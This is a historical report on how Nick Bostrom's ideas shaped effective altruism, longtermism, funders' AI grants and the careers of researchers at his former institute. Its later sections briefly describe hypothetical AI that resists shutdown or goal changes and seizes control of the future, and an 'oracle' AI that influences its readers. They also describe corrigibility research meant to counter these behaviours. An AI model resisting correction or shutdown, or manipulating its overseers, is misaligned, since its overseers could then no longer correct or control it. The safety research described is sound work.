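# Nick Bostrom's influence on effective altruism, longtermism and AI safety

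## What did Bostrom argue, and how did effective altruists take it up?

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who writes about the dangers and possibilities of future technology. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Much of his work concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He also wrote a bestselling book on superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest.

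Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research programme that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It took shape in Oxford around 2009, and its founders there first directed money to charities that fight disease and poverty in poor countries. Over the following decade, many members adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority or, in its strong version, the most important one. Longtermists tend to work on existential risk, and many of them work on AI safety. This field aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI and includes technical research on making systems pursue intended goals.

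Bostrom published a central argument for that change of direction in 2003, about six years before the movement took shape. This timing alone cannot establish how different the movement would have been without him.

### "Astronomical Waste"

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by estimating how many people the universe could support. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. A civilisation with very advanced technology might draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. At those rates, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ simulated minds at once, or roughly 10³⁸ century-long lives per century. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a life, Bostrom also estimated that ten billion biological humans could live around each star, or 10²³ people at a time.

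Each second of delay in settling those stars therefore loses more than ten trillion potential people, even on the biological estimate. Bostrom raised but rejected the inference that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, should want humanity to develop technology as fast as it can. He reasoned that a delay removes only a small part of the future's value, while extinction removes all of it.

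In a simple model, the usable future lasts T years and value accrues at a steady rate. A delay of d years then loses the fraction d/T of the total, while cutting the probability of extinction by p gains, in expectation, the fraction p. The two balance when d = p × T. Galaxies last for billions of years, so if T is one billion and p is one percentage point, or 0.01, the balancing delay is 10 million years. This matches Bostrom's claim that one percentage point less existential risk would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The delays that people can realistically affect run to years or decades. A ten-year delay loses only one part in a hundred million of the total, so even a very slight improvement in the odds of survival outweighs it. Bostrom concluded that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

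The conclusion depends on an aggregative ethics, in which one person's welfare does not count for less because many other happy people exist. Welfare also must not count for less merely because it lies far in the future. In Bostrom's view, a theory that also values diversity, for example, or that discounts the future a little, can reach a similar result if a significant part of the good still adds up across people. He also assumed that future lives would be worth living, which he considered a modest assumption.

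He then described a case in which the argument is much weaker. On a "person-affecting" view, our obligations are primarily to people who exist now or will come to exist, and failing to create extra happy people wrongs nobody. If no one now alive will benefit from settling the stars, extinction is bad on this view mainly because it would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. Bostrom considered that loss comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who held this view could accept all the paper's numbers and still reasonably give to global health.

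Bostrom added that if there is even a 1 per cent chance that some living people will survive long enough to share in that future, perhaps through a breakthrough against ageing, the stakes for them may also be astronomical. They then have a reason to want that future sooner, since anyone who dies of old age before it arrives misses out. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh speed against safety, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety when the two conflict.

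### The 2013 paper and *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defined existential risks as those that are both global and terminal. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) refined the concept and distinguished four kinds of existential catastrophe: humanity could go extinct, stagnate permanently, reach technological maturity in an irremediably flawed form, or reach it in a good form and then ruin its prospects. The paper also turned his case for preventing such catastrophes into a rule he called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He presented it as a rule of thumb for impersonal moral action and acknowledged that other moral ends exist.

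In the paper's best-known passage, Bostrom uses deliberately modest numbers. He supposes that a billion people can live sustainably on Earth and that the planet stays habitable for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸) is therefore worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ expected lives, or a hundred million, which matches his figure of "at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives".

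His second example contains a slip. He took an estimate of 10⁵² future lives, gave it a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and considered a risk reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The product is 10³⁰ lives, but the printed text has a hundred billion times a billion, or 10²⁰, so Bostrom understated his result by a factor of ten billion. The slip does not affect his reasoning, which shows how little the exact figures matter to an argument of this type. Some philosophers, including Thorstad, distrust such arguments for related reasons. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad's critique, opens with the 10¹⁶ passage.

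Bostrom also needed to identify where the danger lies, because the size of the stakes alone does not determine what people should work on. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so he thought asteroids and supervolcanoes were unlikely to end it within the next century. It has no such record with biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology or machine intelligence. He reported that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, but cautioned that these estimates rest heavily on subjective judgment. He suggested that funding more analysis of the risks might be the most cost-effective step available.

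Bostrom's own work soon came to focus on machine intelligence. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, recalls that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and found the chapter on AI "getting out of hand". That chapter grew into *Superintelligence* (2014). The book's case for concern rests on two claims that Bostrom had set out in a 2012 paper. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not have good aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that most final goals give an agent reasons to gather resources, keep itself running and stop others from changing its goals. In Bostrom's usual example, a system told to improve a paperclip factory converts the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip production, without any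 malice towards people. He inferred that a superintelligence with badly chosen goals could take control of the future, and that its builders would need to work out how to control it before they switched it on.

### Where the ideas came from

Most of these components predate Bostrom's work. The core moral argument comes from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people believe the reverse. His reason was that only the second war destroys the rest of human history. Bostrom quotes the passage at length and adds the cosmic scale, the trade-off between safety and speed, and the extension from extinction to other permanent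 losses. The scale also had a precedent in an estimate by the astronomer Milan Ćirković of the lives lost through delay, which Bostrom cites.

The Canadian philosopher John Leslie provided a model for studying human extinction as a subject in its own right. His book *The End of the World* (1996) surveyed the ways humanity might die out and defended the "doomsday argument", which is probabilistic reasoning from our place in history to the conclusion that the end may be nearer than we think.

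Bostrom's ideas about AI owe most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who belonged with him to the Extropians, an online community devoted to radically improving human life through technology. From the early 2000s, Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would not be benevolent unless its designers made it so. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a journalist's history of people who work on catastrophic risks, Ough (2025) reports that the two corresponded often and regards their later co-authorship as the moment when Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had also described the convergent drives of AI systems in 2008. Sandberg writes that FHI "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community", giving orthogonality and instrumental convergence as examples, but he does not claim that the institute invented these ideas.

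Bostrom's own contribution was largely synthesis. He combined Parfit's ethics with a general theory of catastrophe and the worries about AI then circulating on mailing lists, and he published the result in journals and a university press book, where other philosophers could cite it.

### From global health to the long-run future

Toby Ord's career closely follows the movement's change of emphasis. Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, resolved to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance after reading Peter Singer's argument that distance does not excuse us from saving a child's life. According to Ough, Ord met the graduate student William MacAskill in 2009, and MacAskill helped him found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. Ord's early research on global health showed that health programmes in poor countries differ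 in cost-effectiveness by several orders of magnitude, so a careless choice can forfeit 99 per cent of the possible benefit.

Ord was concerned with both present suffering and future disasters for years, rather than switching from one to the other after reading Bostrom. He was one of Bostrom's early recruits to FHI, and in 2010 he published a paper with Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand on how to assess very small probabilities of very large disasters. He writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that he was slow to turn to the future because present suffering seemed so much more pressing.

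Ord's *The Precipice* was the first book on existential risk for a wide audience, and Sandberg presents it as the culmination of work that began with Bostrom's early papers. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020) reported that he put the risk from nuclear war at about one in a thousand, and the risk from climate change at the same level. He put the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten, which accounts for most of his total.

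Bostrom's influence on Ord's book is clear in two places. Ord credits him with widening the focus from human extinction, Leslie's subject, to the broader class of existential risks. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the EA Forum, notes that the book's section on AI deals mostly with the sort of scenario Bostrom described in *Superintelligence*.

Nick Beckstead, another early member of the movement, was the first philosopher other than Bostrom to defend the argument at length. In his doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), he argued that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the path humanity follows over millions of years or more. In an essay of the same year, he accepted Bostrom's premise about the size of the future but disputed the step from it to maxipok. He argued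 that the future's size does not by itself favour preventing existential catastrophes over other lasting influences on it. A small but permanent improvement in how civilisation develops could matter as much, and ordinary good works might bring about such "trajectory changes".

By 2014, Bostrom had co-written an FHI report on unprecedented technological risks with Beckstead, MacAskill, Ord and others. MacAskill later wrote *The Case for Strong Longtermism* with Hilary Greaves, also a philosopher at Oxford. They argued that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today, and tried to show that this holds under a range of moral theories, not only total utilitarianism. Ough notes that they refer specifically to "Astronomical Waste", and he lists Bostrom, Parfit and the economist John Broome as the thinkers to whom longtermism is indebted.

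Bostrom also spoke at the movement's 2015 conference in San Francisco, giving a talk on the opportunity costs of delayed technology that EA Global (2015) posted as *Nick Bostrom: Astronomical stakes*. By then, effective altruists who accepted his paper's conclusion had begun to use its title phrase, "astronomical waste", to refer to that conclusion. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki, writers who cite the idea in support of longtermism usually mean the cost of never settling the universe. Bostrom had used the phrase for the cost of settling it late, which he went on to treat as less important.

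In FHI's own history, Sandberg describes "substantial cross-pollination" between the institute and effective altruism. He says effective altruists took from FHI the concept of existential risk, the habit of taking humanity's position in the universe seriously, and "macrostrategy", the study of how present actions connect to humanity's long-term outcomes. FHI learned from effective altruism to choose research topics by asking where its staff could make the greatest counterfactual difference. Sandberg warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete, and an institute has an obvious interest in presenting its own history favourably. But the overlap in people supports his claim that the influence was mutual. Ord belonged to both circles from the start, so it is hard to say in his case which group was influencing which.

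### What the surveys show

The best evidence on ordinary effective altruists' views comes from the EA Survey, a poll of self-selected respondents that began in 2014. Global poverty was clearly the most popular cause in the early surveys. Eve McCormick, who wrote up the 2017 results, reported that nearly 41 per cent of respondents called poverty the top priority and about 16 per cent chose AI. But opposition to AI as a cause was fading. The share of respondents who wanted no resources to go to it had dropped from about 16 per cent in the earlier surveys to about 6 per cent.

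Some of this movement reflects people changing their minds. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, matched 184 people who had answered in both 2015 and 2017. Among them, 29 more people raised AI to a top or near-top priority than demoted it, while poverty had a net loss of eight. The sample is small, but it follows the same people instead of comparing different groups. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 40.8 per cent of respondents chose the long-term future when they had to pick a single broad cause. In the same survey, 42 per cent had changed their main cause since joining, and 57 per cent of those who described their earlier cause had moved away from global poverty.

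Elsey and Moss found in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* that 64 per cent of respondents in 2022 gave their highest rating to a longtermist cause and 47 per cent to a near-term one, with many giving both the same top score. Among highly engaged members, 47 per cent favoured only a longtermist cause and 13 per cent only a near-term one. Less engaged members leaned slightly the other way. In the most recent results, from 2024, AI risks and global health now share first place, and about 70 per cent of respondents rate each of them a top or near-top priority (Pedersen and Moss, *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, 2025). Ballan points out in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that only AI and animal welfare have risen steadily since the survey first included them.

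These trends are consistent with Bostrom having influenced the movement, but they don't show how much of the change was due to him. Respondents rated causes without saying who had persuaded them. The membership also turned over. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 Cause Prioritization* cautions that people focused on near-term causes may have left while longtermists joined, which would shift the average ratings even if nobody changed their mind. AI also improved enormously between 2015 and 2024, and that alone could have alarmed people who had never read *Superintelligence*. Others also reached more people than Bostrom did. In Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 How EAs Get Involved*, 47.8 per cent of respondents named 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, as important in drawing them into the movement. Respondents mentioned Peter Singer more often than anyone else when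 describing the particular books, talks and podcasts through which they had first heard of effective altruism.

Concern about AI also does not require Bostrom's argument about the far future. Someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years can worry about it for the sake of people already alive. In 2022, 46 per cent of respondents agreed that the very long-term impact of our actions is the most important consideration in doing good, and 37 per cent disagreed. By 2024, average agreement had fallen by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while ratings of AI risk had risen. But Pedersen and Moss found that respondents who accept the longtermist statement still rate AI risk more highly, and that those who rate it highly would give longtermist causes a markedly larger share of the movement's resources.

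## How did his work affect Open Philanthropy's grants and 80,000 Hours' advice?

Bostrom's influence is easier to trace at Open Philanthropy, a large funder aligned with effective altruism, than in the EA surveys, because one of the funder's leaders, Holden Karnofsky, wrote a detailed account of how he changed his mind about AI. Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. In 2011 they started a separate project for ideas that did not fit GiveWell's search for proven, cost-effective programmes, and this became Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

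Open Philanthropy deliberately gave its leaders' individual judgments great weight when it chose causes, so a change in Karnofsky's views could redirect a lot of money. He described the change in a long personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. In a shorter version for the funder's blog, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that his shift from sceptic to advocate was "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy taking on AI risk. He had also published his views along the way, including in 2012 and 2014, so the evidence doesn't rest only on his memory, which could make the change look tidier than it was.

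### Karnofsky's change of mind

From 2007, several people who later joined the effective altruism movement, including Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, pointed Karnofsky to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" and told him that AI was an especially important source of existential risk. He enjoyed their company but doubted that he should change his priorities on their advice. The paper was a good example of what bothered him, because it drew a very unusual conclusion from simple logic in about five pages. He saw little sign that its admirers had looked into the practical questions, such as whether any realistic threat of human extinction existed and whether governments were already dealing with it. When he tried such arguments on friends, they generally felt that the arguments "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

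The same circle introduced Karnofsky to the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It worked on the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving a powerful AI objectives that match human values. He accepted that such an AI was possible and that nobody could assume its intentions would be good. He held back mainly because so few experts agreed with MIRI. He assumed that every important topic has a community of qualified people, and that if they ignored MIRI, they probably had strong objections they had not bothered to publish.

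In a long public critique of MIRI in 2012, Karnofsky raised what he guessed was the main objection. MIRI expected advanced systems to be "agents", which act in the world to achieve goals. Karnofsky thought that people might instead build "tools", which work out an answer and leave a person to decide what to do with it. He also criticised MIRI for its lack of achievements and endorsements.

In the critique, Karnofsky also rejected an argument he often heard from MIRI's supporters, that its goal was important enough to justify donations even if the chance of success was infinitesimal. MIRI opposed this kind of reasoning, which it called "Pascal's mugging". Karnofsky later found that key staff at MIRI and FHI seldom relied on it either. They generally tried to show that the scenarios they feared were fairly probable, though this sometimes meant only "at least 1%".

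He began to lose confidence in the hidden objections before Bostrom's book appeared. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's concerns or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. His team began a brief investigation of AI risk in January 2014. That June he wrote that researchers were probably neglecting a problem that action might help with, and that he hoped to make it a priority if so.

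*Superintelligence* came out the following month. Karnofsky considers its publication and the reaction to it his "most dramatic update" on the subject, though the book's arguments did not prompt that update. He had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, but stated more clearly and carefully. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it.

Instead, the book attracted a great deal of favourable attention. This gave specialists a good reason to publish any decisive objection they had, but Karnofsky found none of the criticisms he saw compelling. He also saw no AI researcher make the argument about tools and agents that he had made himself. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, so those colleagues could not have already considered and rejected them. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher,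 agreed that there was a value alignment problem.

This inference depends on Karnofsky's own judgment that none of the critics was persuasive. A shortage of good objections is also weaker evidence when few specialists have thought about the question. Karnofsky acknowledged that his reasons were "far from conclusive" and that people who kept his earlier view were not necessarily unreasonable.

Even so, the episode is good evidence that Bostrom made a difference. MIRI had been making similar arguments for years without much success, and Karnofsky changed his mind when he saw how people received Bostrom's version. Bostrom's clearer writing and his position at Oxford probably helped, but interest in AI was also growing quickly at the time, which would have made people more receptive to the book.

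Karnofsky's team paused its investigation to wait for a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, organised it, and FHI took part. The open letter that followed and the reports he heard from the conference convinced Karnofsky that there were no strong hidden objections, though he thought the letter was too broadly worded to be a clear endorsement of *Superintelligence*. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of no one who had clearly thought more about the issues than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI.

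Several of his other reasons had little to do with Bostrom. He learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools. He found the inner workings of deep learning systems much harder to inspect than he had expected. MIRI had become better run. His reading in the history of philanthropy and science persuaded him that people sometimes achieve a great deal through careful reasoning, without testing and adjusting their ideas at each step.

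Elon Musk's $10 million gift to FLI in 2015 raised a new worry that AI risk might no longer need more donors. Open Philanthropy examined FLI's call for research proposals and decided to co-fund the grants. FHI researchers received $1.8 million from that round, according to Sandberg. Open Philanthropy then commissioned a survey of the field from Daniel Dewey, whom FHI had hired as an AI safety researcher in 2012. Over the same year, Karnofsky came to expect transformative AI sooner. In 2016 he argued publicly that the cause was an outstanding opportunity for philanthropists, and Open Philanthropy made it a priority.

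### The grants to FHI

Open Philanthropy first supported FHI in 2016 with a small grant to hire Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist. In 2017 it gave $1,995,425 in general support. FHI was then spending about £1 million a year and depended on academic grants that arrived irregularly. It planned to add £1 million of the 2017 grant to its reserves, partly so that it could offer people jobs without waiting on another grant application. It planned to spend the rest on junior staff.

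Nick Beckstead, who had by then moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy (2017) reported that he thought Bostrom "a particularly original and insightful thinker". He regarded *Superintelligence* as FHI's most significant output and the best strategic analysis of AI risk anyone had produced, and he hoped the grant would help Bostrom produce more. He also valued FHI's technical collaboration with Google DeepMind and the breadth of its researchers.

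Open Philanthropy also published reservations about the grant. It believed that Bostrom was responsible for a substantial fraction of FHI's most impactful work. Because that work was already funded and he gave junior researchers relatively little guidance, Open Philanthropy expected steeply diminishing returns from extra money. This is in some tension with Beckstead's hope that the grant would increase Bostrom's output. Open Philanthropy was also concerned about FHI's limited experience of policy and limited expertise in machine learning and biotechnology, though it thought recent hires would help.

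Beckstead was not an independent judge of the institute or of Bostrom's work. He had worked at the institute, and his doctoral thesis defended an argument close to Bostrom's. Karnofsky disclosed in 2016 that he was Beckstead's housemate and had encountered some of the movement's views through him. Karnofsky thought that his social circle had affected his opinions, but only to a relatively minor degree. However, the published reservations show that Open Philanthropy did look for weaknesses.

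Beckstead also investigated the much larger award of July 2018, worth up to £13,428,434 over three years, or roughly $17.5 million at the time. The University of Oxford put the figure slightly lower in *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* and announced the donation as the largest in the history of its philosophy faculty. Only £6 million was committed up front, and the rest depended on hiring. The largest parts of the award were for a training programme under the FHI researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance, rather than for Bostrom's own research.

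Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* later recorded $12,250,810 of the award as committed. Sandberg explains that much of that money went unspent because the faculty stopped FHI from hiring. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists eight awards to FHI, totaling about $20.4 million.

| Purpose of award | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness (2016) | $115,652 |
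| General support (2017) | $1,995,425 |
| Work on global catastrophic risks (2018) | $12,250,810 |
| Doctoral positions (2020) | $939,263 |
| Research Scholars Programme, first award | $1,586,224 |
| Research Scholars Programme (2021) | $3,121,861 |
| Administrative and operational support | $400,000 |
| Survey of economists | $30,000 |

Bostrom had finished his most influential work before the first of these grants arrived, so they cannot explain how he came to write it. Sandberg estimates that between 2005 and 2016 about 60 per cent of FHI's funding came from the Oxford Martin School, with the rest split equally between the insurer Amlin and private donors. The sums he gives for those sources add up to roughly £4.2 million, less than a third of what Open Philanthropy offered in 2018. *Superintelligence* helped to attract the later money, which was largely for other researchers' work.

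### 80,000 Hours

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours grew out of a talk that Benjamin Todd and other students gave in Oxford in 2010. About 24 people attended, and Todd says that around six of them eventually changed their lives as a result. He later founded the organisation with MacAskill, naming it after the number of hours in a typical career. It has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, according to 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). That ranking could affect many people's choices, since 80,000 Hours has drawn many into effective altruism.

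In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Todd recalled that the organisation's founders were interested in AI very early, partly because they happened to overlap with Bostrom in Oxford. He said the argument at that stage was the very general one that computing power was growing and would at some point be enough for human-level AI.

Todd attributes the stronger emphasis on AI from 2016 to other events. DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and this persuaded him that deep learning would bring further breakthroughs. The recent founding of OpenAI showed that people were betting heavily on the approach. Few researchers were working on the risks, and many in the field still dismissed them. This mattered because 80,000 Hours looks for problems that are big, neglected and potentially solvable. Todd wrote a short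 "call to arms" about AI that year.

Bostrom's influence on Todd is clearer when Todd explains why he would rather reduce risks than speed up progress. In the same interview, he retold the argument of "Astronomical Waste" that delaying progress loses a great deal, but extinction would lose far more. He joked that "Beff Jezos", the online persona of a campaigner for faster AI development, had read only the first half of the paper. He also mentioned a paper in which Ord works through the argument in more detail. Todd then added his own reason, that perhaps a million people are making AI more capable while only thousands are trying to prevent its worst dangers.

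Bostrom's ideas could also have reached 80,000 Hours indirectly. MacAskill and Ord had both written with him by 2014, and Open Philanthropy, the organisation's main funder, made AI a priority in the same year that 80,000 Hours ranked it first. These connections are plausible routes, but they are much weaker evidence of his influence than Todd's own statements. People can reach the same conclusion without one having persuaded the other, and a funder can support an organisation without shaping its advice. Ord, MacAskill, Beckstead and Todd also belonged to the same small Oxford circle, so their agreement is not four independent signs of Bostrom's influence.

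In April 2025, 80,000 Hours went further and focused its new work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. It kept its older articles online but planned little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and less work on building the effective altruism community. It acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" and that other causes would get less attention.

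80,000 Hours explained that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also saw a chance to influence the technology before laws and norms became fixed, and thought that too few people were working on the risks. The announcement does not mention Bostrom, and none of these reasons depends on longtermism. The organisation still describes its goal as doing the most good "over the long term", so a longtermist outlook remains in the background. The original announcement referred to AGI by 2030, but in 2026 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade" because it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

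Todd published a fully rewritten edition of his book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, in May 2026. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast that month, he argued mainly from recent forecasts of AI progress. Jack Clark of Anthropic had estimated a 60 per cent chance that AI would automate AI research by the end of 2028. Todd thought such automation could compress something like five years of progress into one.

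80,000 Hours put the loss of control over autonomous AI, the danger that Bostrom made famous in *Superintelligence*, at the top of its list of problems in 2026. The concentration of power in the hands of a company or government came second, and Todd described it as a newer addition. Engineered pandemics came third, and Todd thinks they will eventually be possible even without AI.

### Coefficient Giving's spending on AI

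Coefficient Giving's AI budget is now far larger than anything it gave to FHI. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building. The funder was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is nearly eight times its total awards to FHI.

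Coefficient Giving's reasons for this growth do not depend on Bostrom's arguments. Many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did, and the head of the programme agrees, citing rapid technical progress, AI agents that write software, the revenue of AI companies and personal experience of using the technology. Coefficient Giving also expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money well. *Superintelligence* helped persuade Karnofsky to start funding this work when few others did, but it does not explain a threefold increase in a single year.

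The funder has not adopted Bostrom's view that reducing existential risk should come before everything else. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025. Its AI commitments were therefore at most about a third of the total. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reported that its 2026 commitment to the global health programmes GiveWell recommends was $1 billion, about as much as it expected to commit to AI. Including that sum, it has promised those programmes $4.5 billion by the end of 2028.

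## What did researchers from Bostrom's institute go on to do?

Much of Open Philanthropy's money for FHI paid for people other than Bostrom, so some of his influence may have come through the researchers he employed. Several of them later took senior posts at AI companies or founded their own organisations. How much credit he deserves for their careers depends on what they did at FHI and whether they would have entered the field anyway.

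### How the institute worked

FHI began in 2005 with three years of funding, and Bostrom hired three researchers. Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy*, his chapter on the institute, that Bostrom wanted "brainpower especially", along with a willingness to work on questions with no settled method. Bostrom compared his staff to jewels and wanted their setting to have as few distractions as possible. They had no teaching duties.

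The institute's researchers had less freedom to choose their topics in the early years. Sandberg recalls that they sometimes had to work on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills", and an EU-funded project on human enhancement took up much of their time until 2008. As funding improved, the pressure to publish in academic journals eased. Staff held few planning meetings and did much of their thinking together at whiteboards. Their subjects ranged from AI safety to what music would be like if time had more than one dimension.

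Bostrom offered contracts of two or three years. Oxford makes it very hard to dismiss anyone, so short contracts let him take a chance on unusual candidates. Sandberg estimates that FHI extended about 30 per cent of these contracts, and he thinks the policy favoured people who loved the work over careerists. It probably also put off good researchers who had families to support or permanent jobs to give up. Since most recruits left after one contract, FHI was bound to produce many alumni, regardless of how much it taught them.

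In 2018 FHI started the Research Scholars Programme under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, which gave promising young researchers two years to explore. Senior staff had found many job applicants too narrowly focused. FHI also began funding doctoral students from across the university, in subjects from law to zoology. Just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff, as well as interns and visitors.

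Cotton-Barratt had a reputation for spotting talented people and steering them towards productive research. Bostrom was more remote and, as Open Philanthropy had noted, gave junior researchers relatively little guidance. Tanya Singh, who held senior operations roles at FHI for five years and was sometimes Bostrom's assistant, told Ough that she had knocked on his office door only seven or eight times. Junior staff probably learned more from Cotton-Barratt and from each other than from Bostrom directly.

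### Toby Ord

Ord was one of the few who stayed until the end. In 2006 he and Bostrom published the "reversal test", a way to detect bias towards the status quo. Suppose someone objects to a technology that would raise human intelligence. The test is to ask whether lowering intelligence would be an improvement. Anyone who thinks both changes would be bad needs to explain why the present level is the best. Without that explanation, the objection may only reflect attachment to how things are.

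Toby Ord's 2010 paper with Sandberg and Hillerbrand was about the chance that an estimate of a very small risk is itself mistaken. Suppose physicists calculate that a particle accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed. If the true danger in that case is one in a thousand, the possibility of error contributes a risk of one in a million (10⁻³ × 10⁻³), which is a thousand times the physicists' figure.

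Ord also strengthened the case for Bostrom's view that natural hazards are a small part of existential risk. In 2019, he, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall concluded from humanity's roughly 200,000 years of survival that natural causes almost certainly have less than a one-in-14,000 chance of wiping us out in any given year.

Ord is now a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and a board member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to his staff profile, *Dr Toby Ord*. He is also an affiliate of Forethought, an Oxford research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and has advised Google DeepMind (Forethought's *Toby Ord*). He seems to disagree with Bostrom's view in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI would probably improve explosively once it neared human level. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded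 in July, Ord doubted that self-improving AI systems would set off such an explosion.

### Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman

Armstrong, a mathematician, became one of FHI's first technical AI safety researchers in 2011. With Sandberg and Bostrom, he studied "oracle" AI, a system that its designers confine to answering questions. An oracle cannot act on the world directly, but it can influence the people who read its answers, so the three examined ways to control it.

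Armstrong also proposed "utility indifference" as a way to stop an AI that maximises some score from resisting shutdown, which Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts it would do. The designers add a compensating amount to the score, so that the AI's expected total is the same whether or not someone presses the off switch. The AI then gains nothing by blocking the off switch or by pressing it.

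In 2015 Armstrong and three researchers at MIRI, including Yudkowsky, examined this idea as part of a broader goal they called "corrigibility", meaning that a system accepts correction from its operators. They found that indifference was not enough because an indifferent system has no reason, for instance, to keep the switch working or to make sure people can switch off any new systems it builds. A year later, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind proved that people can repeatedly interrupt some types of learning system without teaching them to resist interruption.

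Armstrong later co-founded Aligned AI, a start-up that tries to build fundamentally safe AI systems. He was its chief mathematician in 2025, when Ough's book appeared.

Before that, in a 2013 paper with Bostrom and Shulman, he had modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A weaker team can therefore win by taking fewer precautions. For example, a team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.1 scores 0.5 and beats a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.4. The winner's AI has a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster, compared with 50 per cent if the other team had won.

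The three authors found that extra teams and greater hostility between them can raise the danger. More surprisingly, so can knowing more about their own and each other's capabilities, because it leads teams to take greater risks. The model leaves out a great deal, including regulation and agreements between the teams, but it gave FHI an early way to study a problem that later became central to AI governance.

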